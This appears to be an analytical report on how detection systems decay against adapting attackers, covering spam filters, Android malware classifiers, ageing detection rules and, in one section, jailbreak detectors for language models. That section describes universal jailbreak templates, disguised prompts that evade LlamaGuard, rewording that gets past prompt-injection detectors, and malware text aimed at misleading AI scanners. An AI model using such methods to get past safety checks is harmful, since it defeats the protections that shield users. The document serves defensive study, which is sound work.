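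Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list had received. With the lowest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, the two filters missed this many of the 481:

| What the spammer may do | Ordinary filter | Adjusted filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | Not tested |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
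| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words thus defeated the ordinary filter completely, and the adjusted filter recovered all of the loss. It also reduced false positives from two to none or one, but that difference is too small to be strong evidence.

The recovery depends on strong assumptions. Both players know each other's costs, and the spammer knows exactly how the operator has trained the filter. He believes the operator does not anticipate a disguise, but the operator correctly expects him to choose the cheapest one. The operator's calculation would miss a spammer who added three more words than he needed, because it covers only the cheapest disguises. Dalvi and colleagues concede that full information is unlikely in practice, though they think each side could make a rough guess.

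In a longer version of the game, the spammer added words and the operator retrained the filter over many rounds. The game never settled, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Once spammers have added "syntax" to all their messages, the retrained filter counts the word as a sign of spam, so they drop it. After the next round of training, the word looks innocent again and they go back to using it. This reappearance happens here because the operator trains each filter only on the latest round's mail.

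The game has one spammer, who can disguise a message or send it unchanged. He can't move to another mail service, and he never gives up. Dalvi and colleagues left for later work games with several adversaries and games in which detection deters attackers from sending more.

### What later models relaxed

Dalvi and colleagues allowed the attacker and defender to want different things, but many later models treated the attacker's gain as exactly the defender's loss. That is too pessimistic for spam, since a spammer wants sales and doesn't care how many false positives the filter makes. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) drops this worst-case assumption. In its model, the defender first commits to a filter, then the senders see it and change their mail, with a penalty that grows with the size of the change. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial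 Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) studies the case in which neither side sees the other's move, and derives conditions for a stable outcome.

The 2011 study tested its filters on real mail in date order, training them on small samples from the oldest 4,000 messages of each collection. On the three collections that covered several years, filters designed for senders who react generally did better than ordinary filters on later mail. On the fourth, which covered only three months, the two kinds performed about equally. The advantage also shrank as the training samples grew. A filter built to tolerate changed messages would do better under any drift in the mail, whatever its cause, so the result doesn't prove that the spammers were reacting to filters.

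*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) models an attacker who keeps what he gains from an attack even if defenders detect it. The maker of a malicious app, for example, keeps the money it earned before the app store removed it. Once detected, the attacker loses the chance to make later attacks. Both sides can adapt fully in this model, whereas each adapts once in Dalvi's single-round game.

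Dritsoula and colleagues find that the defender must choose the rule partly at random. If a bank always flags thefts above $50, thieves take $49. Suppose the bank instead varies the limit randomly from day to day, and being caught costs a thief $50 in future income. Stealing $20 rather than $10 gains him $10, but if the larger theft is 20 percentage points more likely to be flagged, it also adds $10 to his expected loss. He then has no reason to prefer $20 to $10, and no known limit to stay just below.

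Most of these models still assume that each player knows the other's costs well. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, call this unrealistic in security, where people hide what they know, and propose that the defender instead assign probabilities to the attacker's aims and costs. They also show that a small change may be enough for an attack to succeed. Adding one word common in legitimate mail raised a naive Bayes filter's false negative rate from 19% to 50% on average, although the result varied a great deal between repetitions.

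The assumption of a single attacker has been harder to drop. Brückner and Scheffer merge all senders, including honest ones, into one player. Dritsoula and colleagues mention an extension of a related model by Samusevich that allows several types of attacker. Attackers who differ may not all abandon a pattern together. Imagine ten spammers who all earn what the first one did, but whose switching costs run from $200 to $2,000 in steps of $200. When a new pattern lasts ten days, seven of them switch. When it lasts five, only three do, and the other seven stay, move or quit. One would expect such a population to use a mixture of old and new techniques in the same month, even if every spammer calculates correctly.

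### How attackers find out

An attacker can act on the inequality only if he knows that the blocked share has risen. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) replaced Dalvi's fully informed spammer with one who has to learn about the filter by submitting messages and seeing which ones it flags. He needs only to find a lightly altered message that passes, not to reconstruct the whole filter. Lowd and Meek proved that he can do this in a feasible number of trials if the filter adds up weighted features. When features are either present or absent and all changes count equally, the message he finds needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. Both results assume that he knows which features the filter uses and can submit any message he likes.

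The answers come in several forms. A bounce, the notice that a mail server has refused a message, reaches the sender at once. A message that goes to the junk folder produces no bounce, but a spammer can open an account at the service and look. A ban is even harder to miss, though it seldom reveals which of the user's actions led to it. Public malware scanners, which check an uploaded file with many antivirus products, let an author test a program before releasing it. (If the scanner passes uploads on to antivirus companies, the test also gives them an early copy.)

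Without such answers, the attacker has to judge from his income whether a filter is blocking his messages. At the Storm botnet's rate of one sale per 12.5 million messages, someone sending a million a day makes a sale about every twelve days. Even if no filter blocks him, he has about a 9% chance of going a month without a sale, so he would need months to be sure that a filter was the cause. The operators of the whole botnet would expect about 72 sales a day and would notice a collapse by the next morning. Large operations are therefore likely to react sooner than small ones, even apart from having more to lose.

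Feedback also makes the search for a new pattern cheaper. Suppose a new wording costs $100 to prepare and one in four gets past the filter. A spammer with a test account pays $400 on average to find one that works. If he has no test account and needs two days of poor sales to recognise each failure, he also loses $960 in income over the three failures he can expect, which brings his total cost to $1,360. Some defenders therefore try to hide whether a message was blocked. Still, Barreno and colleagues recommend designing a defence on the assumption that attackers know the training method and perhaps some of the training data, because overestimating attackers is safer than underestimating them.

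### Has AI made new patterns cheaper?

Rewording a message or rewriting a program takes labour, and language models can do both, so they should lower K. They did in at least one recorded case, when the scam network asked a model to remove the long dashes from its text and so eliminated a telltale feature with almost no effort.

For malware, in November 2025 Google listed programs that use language models or try to mislead them, and gave the status of each. Later coverage often ran the working tools and the experiments together, so it helps to keep them apart:

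| Program | Part played by AI | Status in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | A model writes short commands that gather information from the victim's computer | In use in Ukraine |
| FRUITSHELL | The program contains text meant to mislead AI-based security tools | In use |
| PROMPTFLUX | A model rewrites the program's own code | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | A model writes ransomware scripts while the program runs | Proof of concept |

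PROMPTSTEAL is the best evidence of AI changing a pattern in a real attack. CIO Dive reports that Google saw APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence, using it, and that fresh commands could help the intruders avoid defenders who look for specific snippets of code. FRUITSHELL was also in real use, but its text aimed at an AI-based scanner is a way to evade one kind of defence and doesn't make it easier to replace a detected program.

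PROMPTFLUX would affect switching cost most directly if it worked as intended. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), it was designed to have Google's Gemini model rewrite its code every hour, so T for a signature of its exact code would be at most an hour. But Dataconomy describes it as experimental, and CIO Dive adds that it could not break into systems by itself. It would also lower switching cost less than it might seem to, because recompiling already gets a program past a blocked file hash, and tools that scramble malware automatically are much older than language models. Contacting an AI service every hour also creates a new pattern for defenders to detect, and the program stops changing if the provider cuts off its access. Google disabled the assets connected with PROMPTFLUX.

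Evidence from the following months is more about attackers' ordinary work than about self-changing programs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers became more productive at researching targets, social engineering (tricking people into helping an attack) and developing malware in the last quarter of 2025. ThaiCERT's *Google Reports Hackers Using Gemini to Develop Malware and Conduct End-to-End Cyberattacks* (2026) says Google observed attackers using Gemini for tasks that included writing phishing messages and debugging code. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026) describes malware that requests code from Gemini while it runs.

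So attackers were using AI for the kind of work that goes into a new pattern. Measuring how much this saved them would require comparing the time or money needed to replace a detected phishing message or program with and without AI. Attackers can probably do more now than was observed in 2025, because models have since become much better at programming.

How much AI reduces K, the cost of switching patterns, must depend on what the attacker has to replace. Suppose a switch costs $1,200, with $900 spent on writing and $300 on new web addresses. If AI cuts the cost of writing by 90%, K falls to $390. If only $200 went on writing and the rest on accounts and servers, the same cut would reduce K to $1,020. AI therefore makes it much cheaper to evade a rule that matches wording, but has less effect on the cost of evading one that matches something the attacker has to rent or build up over time.

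AI may change the other terms too. A more convincing phishing message raises v and automation can raise N, and either increase makes a new pattern worth more. AI may also change who the attackers are. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Begin Using LLM Models to Develop “Intelligent Malware”* (2025) cites experts who expect such tools to lower the technical barrier for beginners, some of whom could not previously have produced a new pattern.

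Defenders can use the same models to write rules faster, which shortens T. If AI cuts the spammer's switching cost from $1,200 to $300, but defenders detect a new pattern in 2.5 days instead of 10, the most he should pay to switch falls from $1,600 to $400. He still switches, now four times as often, but each switch leaves him $100 better off than staying, down from $400.

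## How quickly does a classifier that is never updated lose accuracy?

A spam filter that nobody updates misses more spam each time a spammer finds a pattern it doesn't recognise. Researchers can measure how quickly a classifier loses accuracy by training it on old data and testing it on newer data. Many researchers who tested malware classifiers did not do this, and they reported far better results than users could have expected in practice.

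### Testing in time order

The usual test shuffles all the labelled examples, trains the classifier on most of them and tests it on the rest. In ten-fold cross-validation, researchers split the shuffled data into ten parts and test on each part once, training on the other nine. This is sound when future inputs resemble past ones, but with malware it trains the classifier on samples that would not have existed yet in real use. Malware comes in families whose members share much of their code. If a new family with fifty variants appears in November 2016, shuffling puts about forty-five of them into the training data, which makes the other five easy to detect. A classifier trained in 2014 would have had to detect all fifty without training on any of them.

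Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much difference this makes. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, and retested two published classifiers. DREBIN looks at features such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid looks at which functions in an app call which others. The score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged apps that really are malware) with recall R (the share of malware that the classifier flags, or one minus the false negative rate):

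F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| How the researchers divided the apps | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on later apps, testing on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row resembles real use. The result in the third row is too high because a classifier can score well there by telling old apps from new ones, for instance by whether they use a function that Android introduced in between.

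Pendlebury and colleagues turned these findings into three rules. All training data must be older than all test data. The malware and the harmless apps in each test period must come from that same period. The share of malware in the test data must match the share in real use. They put that share at about 10% for Android, based on estimates between 6% and 18.8%.

The third rule matters because precision depends on how common attacks are. Take a classifier that catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 2% of harmless apps. Among 1,000 apps with 100 malicious ones, it catches 80 and raises 18 false alarms, so its F1 is 0.81. If only ten are malicious, the same classifier catches eight and raises about twenty false alarms, and its F1 drops to 0.42. Including too much malware in the test can hide decay completely. When Pendlebury and colleagues used 90% malware in both training and testing, the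 two classifiers scored 0.94 and 0.96 even in time order, but flagging every app would have scored 0.95.

To compare classifiers over a whole period, the researchers defined a score called *area under time*:

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(x_k) + f(x_{k+1})] / 2

Here f is any performance measure (such as F1), x_k is the k-th test period, N is the number of periods, and the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. AUT is the average height of the performance curve. A classifier that scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months has an AUT of (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7. A classifier that scores 0.7 every month has the same AUT, so the number has to be read together with the curve.

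Over 24 months, DREBIN had an AUT of 0.58, MaMaDroid 0.32, and a deep-learning classifier 0.64. DREBIN did better than the deep-learning classifier for the first few months but worse later, so the better choice depends on how long the classifier will run without updates. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition that still uses AUT to rank Android malware detectors, over four rounds of apps from 2020 to 2022 with nine harmless apps for every malicious one.

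Most of the lost accuracy came from missed malware. Averaged over the two years in the same way, precision was 0.75 for DREBIN and 0.77 for MaMaDroid, but recall was 0.48 and 0.20. Some of those misses were due to the low share of malware in the training data rather than the classifier's age. Raising that share from 10% to 50% for MaMaDroid cut its misses from 5,689 to 2,689 but increased its false positives from 274 to 4,160. An operator can therefore catch some of the missed malware without any new data, if users will tolerate more false alarms.

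### Android malware from 2013 to 2025

Newer datasets cover much longer periods. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, gathered just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 (the archive they used had no valid entries for 2015). They trained four kinds of classifier on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. These are the results for the one that did best at the start:

| Apps in the test | F1 | False negative rate | False positive rate |
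|---|---|---|---|
| Last month of 2013 and of 2014 | 0.97 | 2% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 51% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64% | 1.3% |

The researchers aimed for equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps, but only about 37% of the apps are malware. F1 would be lower in real use, where malware is rarer, but the two error rates don't depend on the proportion of malware. The first row slightly overstates the classifier's performance, because the classifier had already trained on apps from 2014 when it was tested on those from December 2013.

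As the classifier aged, false positives became rarer but misses rose sharply. Haque and colleagues suggest that false positives fell because harmless apps behave more consistently over time. However, *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a later study by an overlapping team, compared 858,859 apps with those of 2013 and found that the features of harmless apps had changed more than those of malware. A likelier explanation is that the classifier had learned what the malware of 2013 and 2014 looked like and passed anything else, including new malware. An operator who watched only for complaints about false alarms would then think the classifier was improving.

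Kamol and colleagues found a similar loss when they trained the same kind of classifier on apps from 2013 alone. Its F1 was 0.92 on apps from 2014, 0.40 on those from 2016 and 2017, and 0.36 on later ones. A method that retrains every month on 400 newly labelled apps slowed the loss but did not stop it. Its F1 fell from 0.96 at first to 0.71 in the later years.

These figures may understate how much malware the classifiers missed. Both teams counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus products on VirusTotal, a public scanning service, flagged it, and as harmless if none did. Malware that every product missed would count as harmless, and a classifier that passed it would be marked correct. *EMBER2024* (2025), another dataset for testing malware classifiers, includes 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 products on VirusTotal detected at first.

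Two other studies from 2026 tested older detectors on apps from 2017 to 2021. *Moirae* (2026) reports that the accuracy of CL-Malware, trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, fell from 92.46% in 2017 to 61.50% in 2021. Accuracy understates the decline because it also counts correct answers on harmless apps. If half of the apps were malware and the detector raised no false alarms, it would have caught 85% of the malware in 2017 and only 23% in 2021. *MARD* (2026) reports 71.43% accuracy for the same detector in 2021, about ten points higher than *Moirae*. Both studies also introduce their own detectors, which look better by comparison if the older ones age badly.

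These tests measure the combined effect of every kind of concept drift. Android changed over the same years, and so did the code libraries that both legitimate developers and malware authors use. The results therefore don't show that malware authors changed their programs to evade these classifiers, most of which were never used outside research.

### A half-life for detection

A simple model makes it easier to say what such decay costs. Let d₀ be the share of attacks that a defence catches on its first day, and h its half-life, the time in which that share falls by half. After t days it catches

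d(t) = d₀ × 2^(−t/h)

of the attacks that arrive. If attacks keep arriving at a steady rate, the total catch over the defence's whole life is the area under this curve:

∫ d₀ × 2^(−t/h) dt = d₀h / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × d₀h

With d₀ = 0.9 and h = 30 days, this comes to about 39 days, so a defence that runs for ever catches as many attacks as arrive in 39 days. The mail service that receives 4,000 spam messages a day would catch about 156,000 of them in total and miss the rest.

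| Day | Share caught on that day | Total caught so far, in days of attack flow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0 |
| 30 | 45% | 19.5 |
| 60 | 22.5% | 29.2 |
| 90 | 11.3% | 34.1 |
| 180 | 1.4% | 38.3 |

The defence catches half of its lifetime total in the first month. Increasing the half-life by a given percentage adds as much to that total as increasing initial accuracy by the same percentage. Raising d₀ from 0.9 to 0.99 eliminates nine-tenths of the early misses and adds 10% to the total, which is the same gain as lengthening the half-life from 30 days to 33. A defence that catches 60% of attacks at first but has a half-life of 60 days catches a larger share than the 90% defence from day 35 onwards, and over its life it catches the equivalent of 52 days of attacks.

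The model applies to the detection rate, not accuracy or F1. Accuracy is unlikely to fall by half, from 92% to 46%, because random guessing scores 50% on a test with equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps.

### When decay isn't exponential

Real detectors often don't follow an exponential curve, which falls by the same fraction in every period. The classifier that Haque and colleagues tested caught 98% of malware at the start and an average of 49% in 2016 and 2017, a period centred two years after its training data ended. That suggests a half-life of two years. With that half-life, an exponential curve would average about 12% from 2018 to 2025, but the classifier caught 36%.

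One possible reason is that some attackers never change, as the spam archives suggested. In that case, the detection rate levels off above zero, and the total number of attacks caught grows without limit. Haque and colleagues also ran their test on an older Android dataset, where the miss rate rose from 22% to 48% within a year and then stayed at about 45% for the next four years.

In other cases, detection holds steady for a while and then drops sharply. *MARD* describes detectors with fixed features that held up through 2017 and 2018 and dropped steeply from 2019. One would expect this where a few large operations send most of the attacks, because the detection rate barely changes until one of them switches attack patterns. Performance can also recover. In the data of Haque and colleagues, it fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, improved from 2019 to 2022, and fell again between 2023 and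 2024. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) distinguishes abrupt, gradual and recurring drift, and a half-life describes only the gradual kind.

An operator can check whether a classifier's detection rate is decaying exponentially by plotting the rate for each month on a logarithmic scale, where exponential decay appears as a straight line. Any two measurements fit a straight line, so a half-life calculated from a single before-and-after comparison is unreliable.

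### Ten months of jailbreaks

For language models, the fullest record of decay concerns *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to answer requests its safety training would make it refuse. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied universal jailbreaks in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*. These are reusable templates into which a user can insert any harmful request, such as a story in which the model has a special mode without rules. The dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries, dated from February to December 2023.

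Most of the jailbreaks have simulated dates. About 3,000 come from 76 templates on JailbreakChat, a website where visitors voted for the jailbreaks that worked. For each day, Piet and colleagues drew ten templates at random. Half the time they weighted the draw by each template's votes so far, to imitate novices who pick something well known, and half the time by its recent gain in votes, to imitate experienced users who follow trends. Another 900 jailbreaks are real prompts posted on Discord, Reddit and similar sites. The researchers relabelled these because the original labels were poor. They gave each template a different harmful request so that a detector couldn't just memorise the requests. The benign queries are real conversations with a chatbot.

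The researchers then trained a detector, a small language model with three billion parameters, on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

The share of jailbreaks the detector missed rose 27-fold, but it still caught 94.5% in the last month. The starting miss rate is also unreliable. The dataset has roughly 360 jailbreaks for every four weeks, so the misses rose from about one to about twenty. Fitting a half-life to the two detection rates, 99.8% and 94.5%, gives nine and a half years. That estimate isn't credible, but it shows how far the detection rate was from halving in 2023. The choice of training data made more difference than nine months without an update. When both detectors wrongly flagged 1% of benign queries, the old one caught 97.5% of the last month's jailbreaks, while PromptGuard, Meta's ready-made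 detector, caught 86.9% over the whole dataset.

Small losses in accuracy can still matter, because a company has to keep its detector's false-alarm rate very low. For example, a service might receive a million prompts a day, of which 1,000 are jailbreaks. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of benign prompts would raise 999 false alarms a day, more than the 945 jailbreaks it would catch. Allowing a 1% false-alarm rate would catch another 30 jailbreaks but increase the false alarms to almost 10,000 a day.

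The false positive rate is hard to hold steady because operators choose the cut-off using past benign prompts. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) points out that the same cut-off may give a different false positive rate when benign traffic changes, and that tidy example prompts can differ greatly from what real users type. A fixed detector can therefore get worse even if attackers change nothing.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

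Piet and colleagues found that their detector needed little extra work to keep up with this drift. Each week, the current version labelled all the new prompts, and the researchers added them to the training data without correcting the labels, then trained the next version. Over the whole period, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the updated detector missed 0.3% of attacks, compared with about 4% for the fixed detector. Retraining with human labels for every prompt did no better.

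A detector can learn from its own answers when each new jailbreak resembles an earlier one. For example, a template from May might reuse the story of an older template with a different ending. The detector recognises the story and labels the prompt as a jailbreak, and retraining on that label teaches it the new ending. In June it can catch a template that has the new ending and a different story. If it had labelled the May template harmless, retraining would have taught it to treat both the story and the ending as safe.

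The method therefore needs a good start and frequent updates. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught in different set-ups. All but the first row come from a single run, so differences of one percentage point or less mean little.

| First training period and retraining | False positive rate | Never updated | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month, then weekly | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
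| One week, then weekly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week, then monthly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| One month, then weekly with only the half of the data it was least sure of | 1% | 98.0% | 97.8% | Not reported |
| One month, then weekly, changing only the model's last layer | 1% | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

In the last two rows the detector would have done at least as well if nobody had touched it.

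### Judging a prompt by its effect

A detector that learns from gradual change has no defence against an attack unlike any before it. For that case, Piet and colleagues built a second system, called *active monitoring*, which tests what a prompt does and ignores how it looks. If the model's answer to a prompt is harmful, a second model separates the prompt's reusable template from the specific request. The system then puts ten other requests into the template, each for a different kind of harm, and sends them to a third model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system concludes that the template is a universal jailbreak.

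At a false positive rate of 1%, monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer and 81.5% of all attempts. The retrained detector caught 99.8% at the same false positive rate. Monitoring did better than the retrained detector against two programs that generate jailbreaks automatically, neither of which appears in the dataset. Among the attacks that produced harmful answers, monitoring caught 51% from one program and 79% from the other, while the retrained detector caught 10% and 14%.

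Those last two figures indicate that the detector in the main experiment would have lost most of its usefulness at once if people had switched to one of these programs. It lost only a few points in nine months because they kept writing variations on familiar templates. Monitoring performed equally well throughout the ten months, but it acts only after the model has given a harmful answer, and it requires at least ten extra model calls for each suspicious prompt. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert human analysts, who could then add new kinds of jailbreak to the detector's training data.

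### Attackers who know about the detector

Piet and colleagues assume that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't write jailbreaks to evade it. They had to assume this because the prompts date from 2023, before the detector existed. The rise from 0.2% to 5.5% is therefore not adversarial drift, because nobody who wrote those prompts was reacting to this detector. They may well have been reacting to another defence. The researchers think jailbreaks evolved because AI companies trained their models to resist the known ones. Visitors to JailbreakChat would have had little reason to vote for a template that no longer worked.

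Lowd and Meek's results suggest that if the detector had been blocking people's prompts, an attacker who could keep submitting variations might have needed only an afternoon to get past it. But novices who copy a popular template might simply have tried the next one on the list.

Later studies offer only indirect evidence. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier, on 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts and on disguised versions of them. LlamaGuard blocked 72% of the plain prompts, but only 50%, 20% and 12% under three kinds of disguise that its training had not covered. This shows how much accuracy a fixed classifier can lose, but not how soon attackers would cause that loss. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) also simulates an attacker, but comes closer to one who adapts. It uses a program that rewords attacks to get past detectors of prompt injection (instructions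 hidden in text that a model reads). Even this weak attacker, with no access to the detector's inner workings, can exploit the detector's reliance on content.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that the security company Sangfor sells to protect its customers' language models. Over two months, an automated system updated the classifier for 14 of 15 new threats, taking 16 to 24 hours for each. Fifteen new threats in two months is much faster than the data from 2023 would suggest. But Sangfor's staff collect new jailbreak techniques from research papers, security forums and their own test attacks as well as from customers, so it is unclear how many of the 15 came from attackers the classifier had blocked.

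In October 2026, *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* still cited Piet and colleagues as evidence that jailbreak detectors degrade over time. A better measurement would need months of human-labelled records from a detector in use, including a sample of the prompts it let through. AI companies could collect such records, but privacy rules make them hard to share, so Piet and colleagues had to simulate most of their jailbreaks from votes on a website.

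## What is a countermeasure worth after its attack has stopped?

The mail service's misspelling rule has caught nothing for half a year, and its engineers still can't agree whether to delete it. What a rule is worth over a year depends on four things, the attacks it blocks, the attacks it deters, its false positives and its running cost:

value = h × (B + D) − c × F − R

B is the number of attacks the rule blocks, and D is the number it deters. Each of these attacks would have done harm h. F is the number of false positives, each of which costs c, and R is the cost of running and maintaining the rule.

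Operators read the hit count as a measure of blocked attacks (B), although it also includes false positives (F). The cost of running one rule (R) is hard to separate from the cost of running thousands together. Deterrence (D) leaves no record, because attackers never sent the attacks it prevented.

D is easy to overestimate as well as to overlook. Suppose the rule did make spammers switch from V1agra to V.i.a.g.r.a, which the filter misses. Customers then receive as many pill advertisements as before, so D is zero even though the spammers have abandoned the pattern. Deleting the rule would change little because the dotted spelling already works. The rule would matter again if the operator also blocked the dotted spelling, because spammers would then have to find a third spelling instead of going back to V1agra.

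### Why old rules pile up

Defenders rarely delete detection rules. Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, traced the history of every rule in two public collections that companies use to search their computers' logs for signs of an intrusion. By April 2026, developers had deleted 283 of the 4,204 rules (7%) in Sigma, a community project, and 345 of the 2,655 (13%) in a collection run by the software company Splunk. These counts may include rules that developers merged into others.

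Katz and Livshits (2018), in *Security*, found a similar imbalance in signatures for Snort, a program that checks network traffic for known attacks. A large public collection gained far more signatures than it lost between 30 December 2007 and 6 September 2016. They used mailing-list announcements to reconstruct its daily additions, removals and changes, which covered 40,884 signatures.

Neither history shows whether the rules ever caught anything. Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán (2022) checked this in *Ruling the Rules*, using nine years of alerts from a company that monitors hundreds of client networks. About 85% of the company's 130,000 rules had never raised an alert. That share may be too high, because the alerts end in mid-2018 but the rule records run to 2021, and the company may have added some of those rules after the alert data ended. The busiest 0.5% of the rules produced 80% of the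 alerts.

The company's rule developers saw no real downside to leaving every rule switched on. One said that a malicious tool may have a new version that the old rule misses, but "you cannot say for certain that an actor wouldn't use the old version". Another said they tended to delete rules only when the rules flooded the analysts with alerts.

Silent rules still take time to run. Katz and Livshits timed three programs with rule sets of different sizes: the antivirus scanner ClamAV checking a 248 MB file, Snort checking 4.1 GB of recorded traffic, and the Brave browser's ad blocker checking 15,507 web addresses. In each case the time rose roughly linearly with the number of rules, so an old rule slows a scanner about as much as a new one does. R is tiny for a single rule, but it adds up when nobody removes any rules for ten years.

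### GitHub's leftover emergency rules

A rule can also get many hits and still do more harm than good. In January 2026, GitHub's *When protections outlive their purpose* described such a case on the company's code-hosting site. People had complained on social media that they were blocked with the error "too many requests" when they had only followed a link or looked at a few pages.

GitHub's engineers traced the errors to rules that staff had added during past attacks and never removed. The rules blocked every request that both shared technical features with earlier abusive traffic and failed checks specific to GitHub. Only 0.5% to 0.9% of the requests with those features also failed the checks, but some of the blocked requests came from ordinary visitors who hadn't logged in. In the hour before the clean-up, the rules wrongly blocked about 3 to 4 of every 100,000 requests to the site.

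This is a small share, but at that rate a site handling a billion requests a day would turn away 30,000 to 40,000 legitimate ones. Someone who only counted hits would have missed the problem, because the rules were still matching many requests. Even after users complained, finding the cause took work, because several layers of GitHub's system can block a request and each keeps its log in a different format.

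GitHub then compared what each rule was blocking now with what it was meant to block. It removed the rules that no longer served their purpose and kept those aimed at continuing threats. It now intends to treat emergency rules as temporary unless someone documents a decision to keep them. GitHub doesn't say whether any abuse returned after the clean-up, so its account gives a figure for F but none for D.

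### Running an old rule on a sample of traffic

Katz and Livshits start from the same difficulty as the two engineers. An attack may disappear because the defence made it unprofitable, or because something else did, such as a lack of buyers for the stolen goods. They point out that researchers can't always distinguish these cases by counting attacks, and that both explanations may be true at once.

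One proposal is to keep the rule after its attack has stopped but run it on only a random share of the traffic, called the sampling rate. A rule with a sampling rate of 10% examines one input in ten, so it produces about a tenth of its former false positives and uses about a tenth of the computing time. If the attack returns, the rule still catches some of it, and the operator can raise the rate again.

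To choose the rates, Katz and Livshits use inputs that the rules have already flagged and that analysts have sorted into attacks and false alarms. If αⱼ is the sampling rate of rule j, and Rᵢⱼ is 1 when that rule would flag input i and 0 otherwise, the chance that at least one rule flags the input is

Pᵢ(α) = 1 − Π (1 − Rᵢⱼαⱼ)

where the product runs over all the rules. An input that matches two rules, each running on half of the traffic, has a 75% chance of being flagged. The program then looks for the rates that minimise

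FP(α) + β × FN(α)

where FP and FN are the false positives and missed attacks that would result, and β is the cost of a miss compared with that of a false positive. Take a rule that catches 10 attacks a day and raises 30 false alarms. If a miss costs five times as much as a false alarm, switching the rule off would save 30 and lose 50, so it stays on. If a miss costs only twice as much, switching it off saves 30 and loses 20.

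When no two rules flag the same input, the best solution is always to run each rule on everything or on nothing. Rates in between come from overlaps between rules and from minimum rates. Katz and Livshits recommend setting a minimum because nobody can be sure that an attack has gone for good, and making it higher for attacks that do more damage. They also suggest giving recent inputs more weight than old ones and correcting for sampling, so that four hits from a rule that sees a tenth of the traffic count as about forty.

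The formula has no term for deterrence. If a rule has deterred every attacker but still raises one false alarm a week, the formula counts only the false alarms, so the program switches the rule off or turns it down to the minimum. Katz and Livshits accept this because they expect the operator to notice a returning attack and react quickly.

How quickly a sampled rule catches a returning attack depends on the number of attempts. If spammers go back to sending 3,000 V1agra messages a day, a rule that runs on 1% of the mail should catch about 30 on the first day. If an intruder tries an old trick on five computers, a rule sampled at the same rate has a 95% chance of missing all five attempts. Katz and Livshits concede that an attacker who knows about the sampling can keep trying until an attempt goes unchecked. He might also choose outdated attacks on purpose, because the rules against them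 run least often.

Katz and Livshits hope that sampling will preserve some deterrence, but it probably won't deter mass attacks much. The hypothetical spammer from the switching example earned $20 a day with the rule fully on and $180 without it. With the rule running on 10% of his mail, he would earn $164, so he would have little reason to stay away. A better reason to sample is that it could help settle the engineers' disagreement. If V1agra messages return soon after the rate goes down, the rule was probably deterring them. If they don't, the result is less conclusive, because spammers may not have noticed the change.

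### Simulated attacks on real signatures

Katz and Livshits tested their method on the Snort history, which has real signatures and dates but no record of the attacks each signature matched, so they simulated the attacks. Each signature's attacks started at about 500 a day and declined along a curve fitted to the signature's lifetime. They set its false positives at a fixed percentage of the attacks, at most 25%, and kept that number constant until the developers next changed the signature. The program recalculated the sampling rates every three days.

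| | False positives avoided | Attacks newly missed |
|---|---|---|
| Some signatures flag the same inputs | 20.1% (9.2 million) | 12.0% (8.1 million) |
| No signatures overlap | 19.2% (9.3 million) | 12.4% (8.0 million) |

Trading missed attacks for fewer false alarms looks better in the percentages than in the totals. In the first row, the method avoided about eight false alarms for every seven attacks it let through. Few operators would accept that for attacks that do serious damage. But the totals pool runs with different values of β, and the method barely lowers the rates when misses are very harmful.

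The simulation can't show whether it is safe to lower the sampling rate of an old rule. Katz and Livshits generated the attacks beforehand, assuming that attacks fade away, so lowering a rate could not cause attackers to return. They also had to leave out most signatures, because a signature's lifetime is known only if developers both added and removed it during the nine years. After further exclusions, only 3,029 of the 40,884 signatures were left. Developers had decided to remove all of these, so they are the signatures with the strongest case for a lower sampling rate.

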